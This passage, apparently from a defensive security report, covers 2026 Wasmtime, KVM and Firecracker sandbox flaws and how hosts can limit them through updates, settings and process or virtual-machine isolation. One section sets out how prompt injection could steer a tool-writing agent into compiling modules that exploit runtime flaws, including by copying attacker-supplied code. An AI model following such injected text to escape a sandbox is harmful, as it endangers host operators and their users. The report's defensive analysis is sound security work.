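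In one of these flaws, the runtime got an address for the converted text from the receiving module and wrote there without checking the address. According to the US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2026-35195*, the write could land up to 4 gibibytes from the start of the module's memory.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-34941* (2026) describes a length check that counted two-byte units as single bytes, so the runtime checked only half of the text it was about to read. In the remaining flaw, described in GitLab's *CVE-2026-34942* (2026), the runtime didn't properly check whether an address was a multiple of the required size, so a hostile module could crash the host.

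A module computes addresses and lengths using data in its linear memory, so a memory bug in a non-malicious module could in principle produce a bad address or length without any new instructions. The advisories are mainly about malicious modules, and it may be hard to cause the same fault through a non-malicious one. Still, a host's developers can't dismiss a runtime flaw just because they wrote all the modules it runs.

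Wasmtime's default settings limited the harm from the unchecked address and the wrong length. Wasmtime reserves 4 gibibytes of addresses for each module's memory, and most of those addresses aren't backed by actual memory. A stray access normally hits one of these and crashes the host process. The crash interrupts everyone the process serves, but it doesn't change the host's permission table. If less space had been reserved and the guard pages removed, the unchecked write could have corrupted the host's data or another module's memory.

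The Wasmi flaw is also hard to classify. Benign modules grow their memory too, often to handle a large input file, so an attacker might influence that growth through data alone.

Two other Wasmtime flaws involved no memory corruption. In one, a module could open a file with the option that empties it, even though the host had refused permission to write. Wasmtime's developers announced a fix in *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21* (2026), a thread started by the maintainer Alex Crichton.

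*CVE-2026-58494* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes a similar gap. When a module renamed a file or created a link to one, Wasmtime checked the module's permission for the directory but not for the file. A module with read-only access to the file could therefore overwrite it. Both checks ran in host code on permissions that the module couldn't change, but the programmers had left out part of the rule, and a host-side check has to cover every operation that can cause the forbidden effect.

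### When hostile text shapes a module

Cloud services that run strangers' code have always had to worry about modules written by attackers. Fastly, for example, runs its customers' programs in Wasmtime. An agent that writes its own tools can put a host in the same position, even if the host's only user is trustworthy, because a prompt injection may influence the next module the host compiles.

How much influence the attacker has depends on what the model produces.

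| What the model supplies | What hostile text can influence | Could it reach the October flaws? |
|---|---|---|
| Input for an existing tool | the tool's data | normally no |
| A script for an interpreter in a module | what the interpreter does | no, unless scripts can load compiled code |
| Source code that the host compiles | the module's instructions, through a compiler | yes, in principle |
| A finished module | every instruction | yes |

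An interpreter gives some protection against a hijacked model attacking the runtime's compiler, because Cranelift compiles only the interpreter, not the scripts it runs. The interpreter is still a bad place to keep permission rules, as the seven Pyodide products showed.

A ban on unsafe Rust gives much less protection, because it prevents the source code from corrupting the module's own memory. The October flaws occur when Cranelift mistranslates a valid module, and source code with no memory errors could still compile to such a module. The Rust compiler makes it harder for an attacker to control the exact instructions, but its developers didn't design it to stop attacks on a runtime.

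The attacker also doesn't have to rely on the model's skill, since the hostile text can include code for the model to copy. The April search showed that language models can produce working examples of runtime flaws when experts direct them.

Checks at an import don't help once a module has escaped the sandbox. ToolPro's host inspects every request that passes through `CALL`, but a module that can write to host memory doesn't have to make a request.

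### Updates

A host's first defence is to install fixes quickly. The maintainers announce security releases on a mailing list shortly before they come out. Crichton's *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-09* (2026) gave three days' notice, as did *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-30* (2026), which preceded a fix for a moderate flaw that could crash the host. The May release had one day's notice.

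Hosts also have to watch which versions the project still supports. Every twelfth version gets two years of support and the others get two months. Support for version 24 ended on 20 August 2026, so it received no fix in October. Between the April and December fixes, version 36 went from 36.0.7 to 36.0.24. A host that checked for updates every few months would have spent much of the year exposed to published flaws.

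Users of an agent framework often can't update Wasmtime separately because the developers build it into the framework, so users have to wait for the next release. After a compiler fix, a host that stores compiled modules should also recompile them, because the old machine code may still contain the error.

### Settings and size limits

Hosts can avoid some flaws by turning off features they don't need. The critical April flaw in Cranelift affected only modules with 64-bit memory addresses. Wasmtime allows 64-bit addresses by default, according to JuliaLang's *Wasmtime*, but many plugins would work without them.

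The same flaw also required the host to have turned off Wasmtime's protection against Spectre, a class of attack that exploits the way processors guess which instructions come next. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-34971* (2026), the protection also goes off when a host stops Wasmtime from using processor faults to catch bad memory accesses. A developer might change that setting for unrelated reasons, such as a conflict with the host's own handling of those faults, and turn off the Spectre protection by accident.

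Keeping the default compiler would have avoided all four Winch flaws, and keeping the guard pages reduced several others to crashes. Neither setting would have avoided the October flaw that affected every processor, because that flaw was in the default compiler.

A host could also refuse modules much larger than its plugins need to be. Both October flaws involved unusually large code in at least some cases, so a size limit might have blocked them, though it wouldn't have helped with the April flaws.

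### A second barrier

A host can also assume that a module will eventually escape and limit what it could reach. For the notes service, the host could run Wasmtime in a separate process with few rights, and keep the table of accounts and the keys in another process. An escaped module would control only the Wasmtime process. To delete a note, it would still have to send a request to the other process, which would look up the session and reject it.

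This works only if the process with the table can identify the user each Wasmtime process serves. If one process runs modules for everyone, an escaped module can make requests as any user. Running a separate process for each user prevents this and also stops an escaped module from reading other users' data.

A virtual machine is a stronger barrier because it gives the code a simulated computer with its own operating system. According to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026), the cloud company Vercel uses a program called Firecracker to run customers' code, including code written by agents, in small virtual machines. Firecracker relies on KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines.

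In October 2026, the same month as the two Wasmtime flaws, Vercel confirmed that a researcher in its reward programme had found a flaw in KVM. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that the flaw let code inside a virtual machine read the host's memory in Vercel's live service. Using it to run code on the host worked only in laboratory tests.

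Firecracker has a further layer of defense for this situation. antiTree (2026), in *Firecracker, io_uring and validating layers of defense*, considers what an attacker could do after taking control of the Firecracker process. Before Firecracker starts, a helper program called the jailer restricts which files the process can see, limits its resources, and gives up its administrator rights. The attacker would therefore begin with few powers.

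The jailer also had a flaw on ARM64. While it still had administrator rights, it changed files without checking whether a link had redirected it to different ones. Firecracker's developers have fixed this.

If the runtime runs inside a separate process or virtual machine, an attacker needs unpatched flaws in both layers at the same time to reach the host. Such an overlap may be more likely than it sounds, since the ARM64 flaw in Cranelift went unfixed for about six years. The extra layer helps most when a flaw in one layer becomes public, because the other layer still protects the host until the operator installs the fix.
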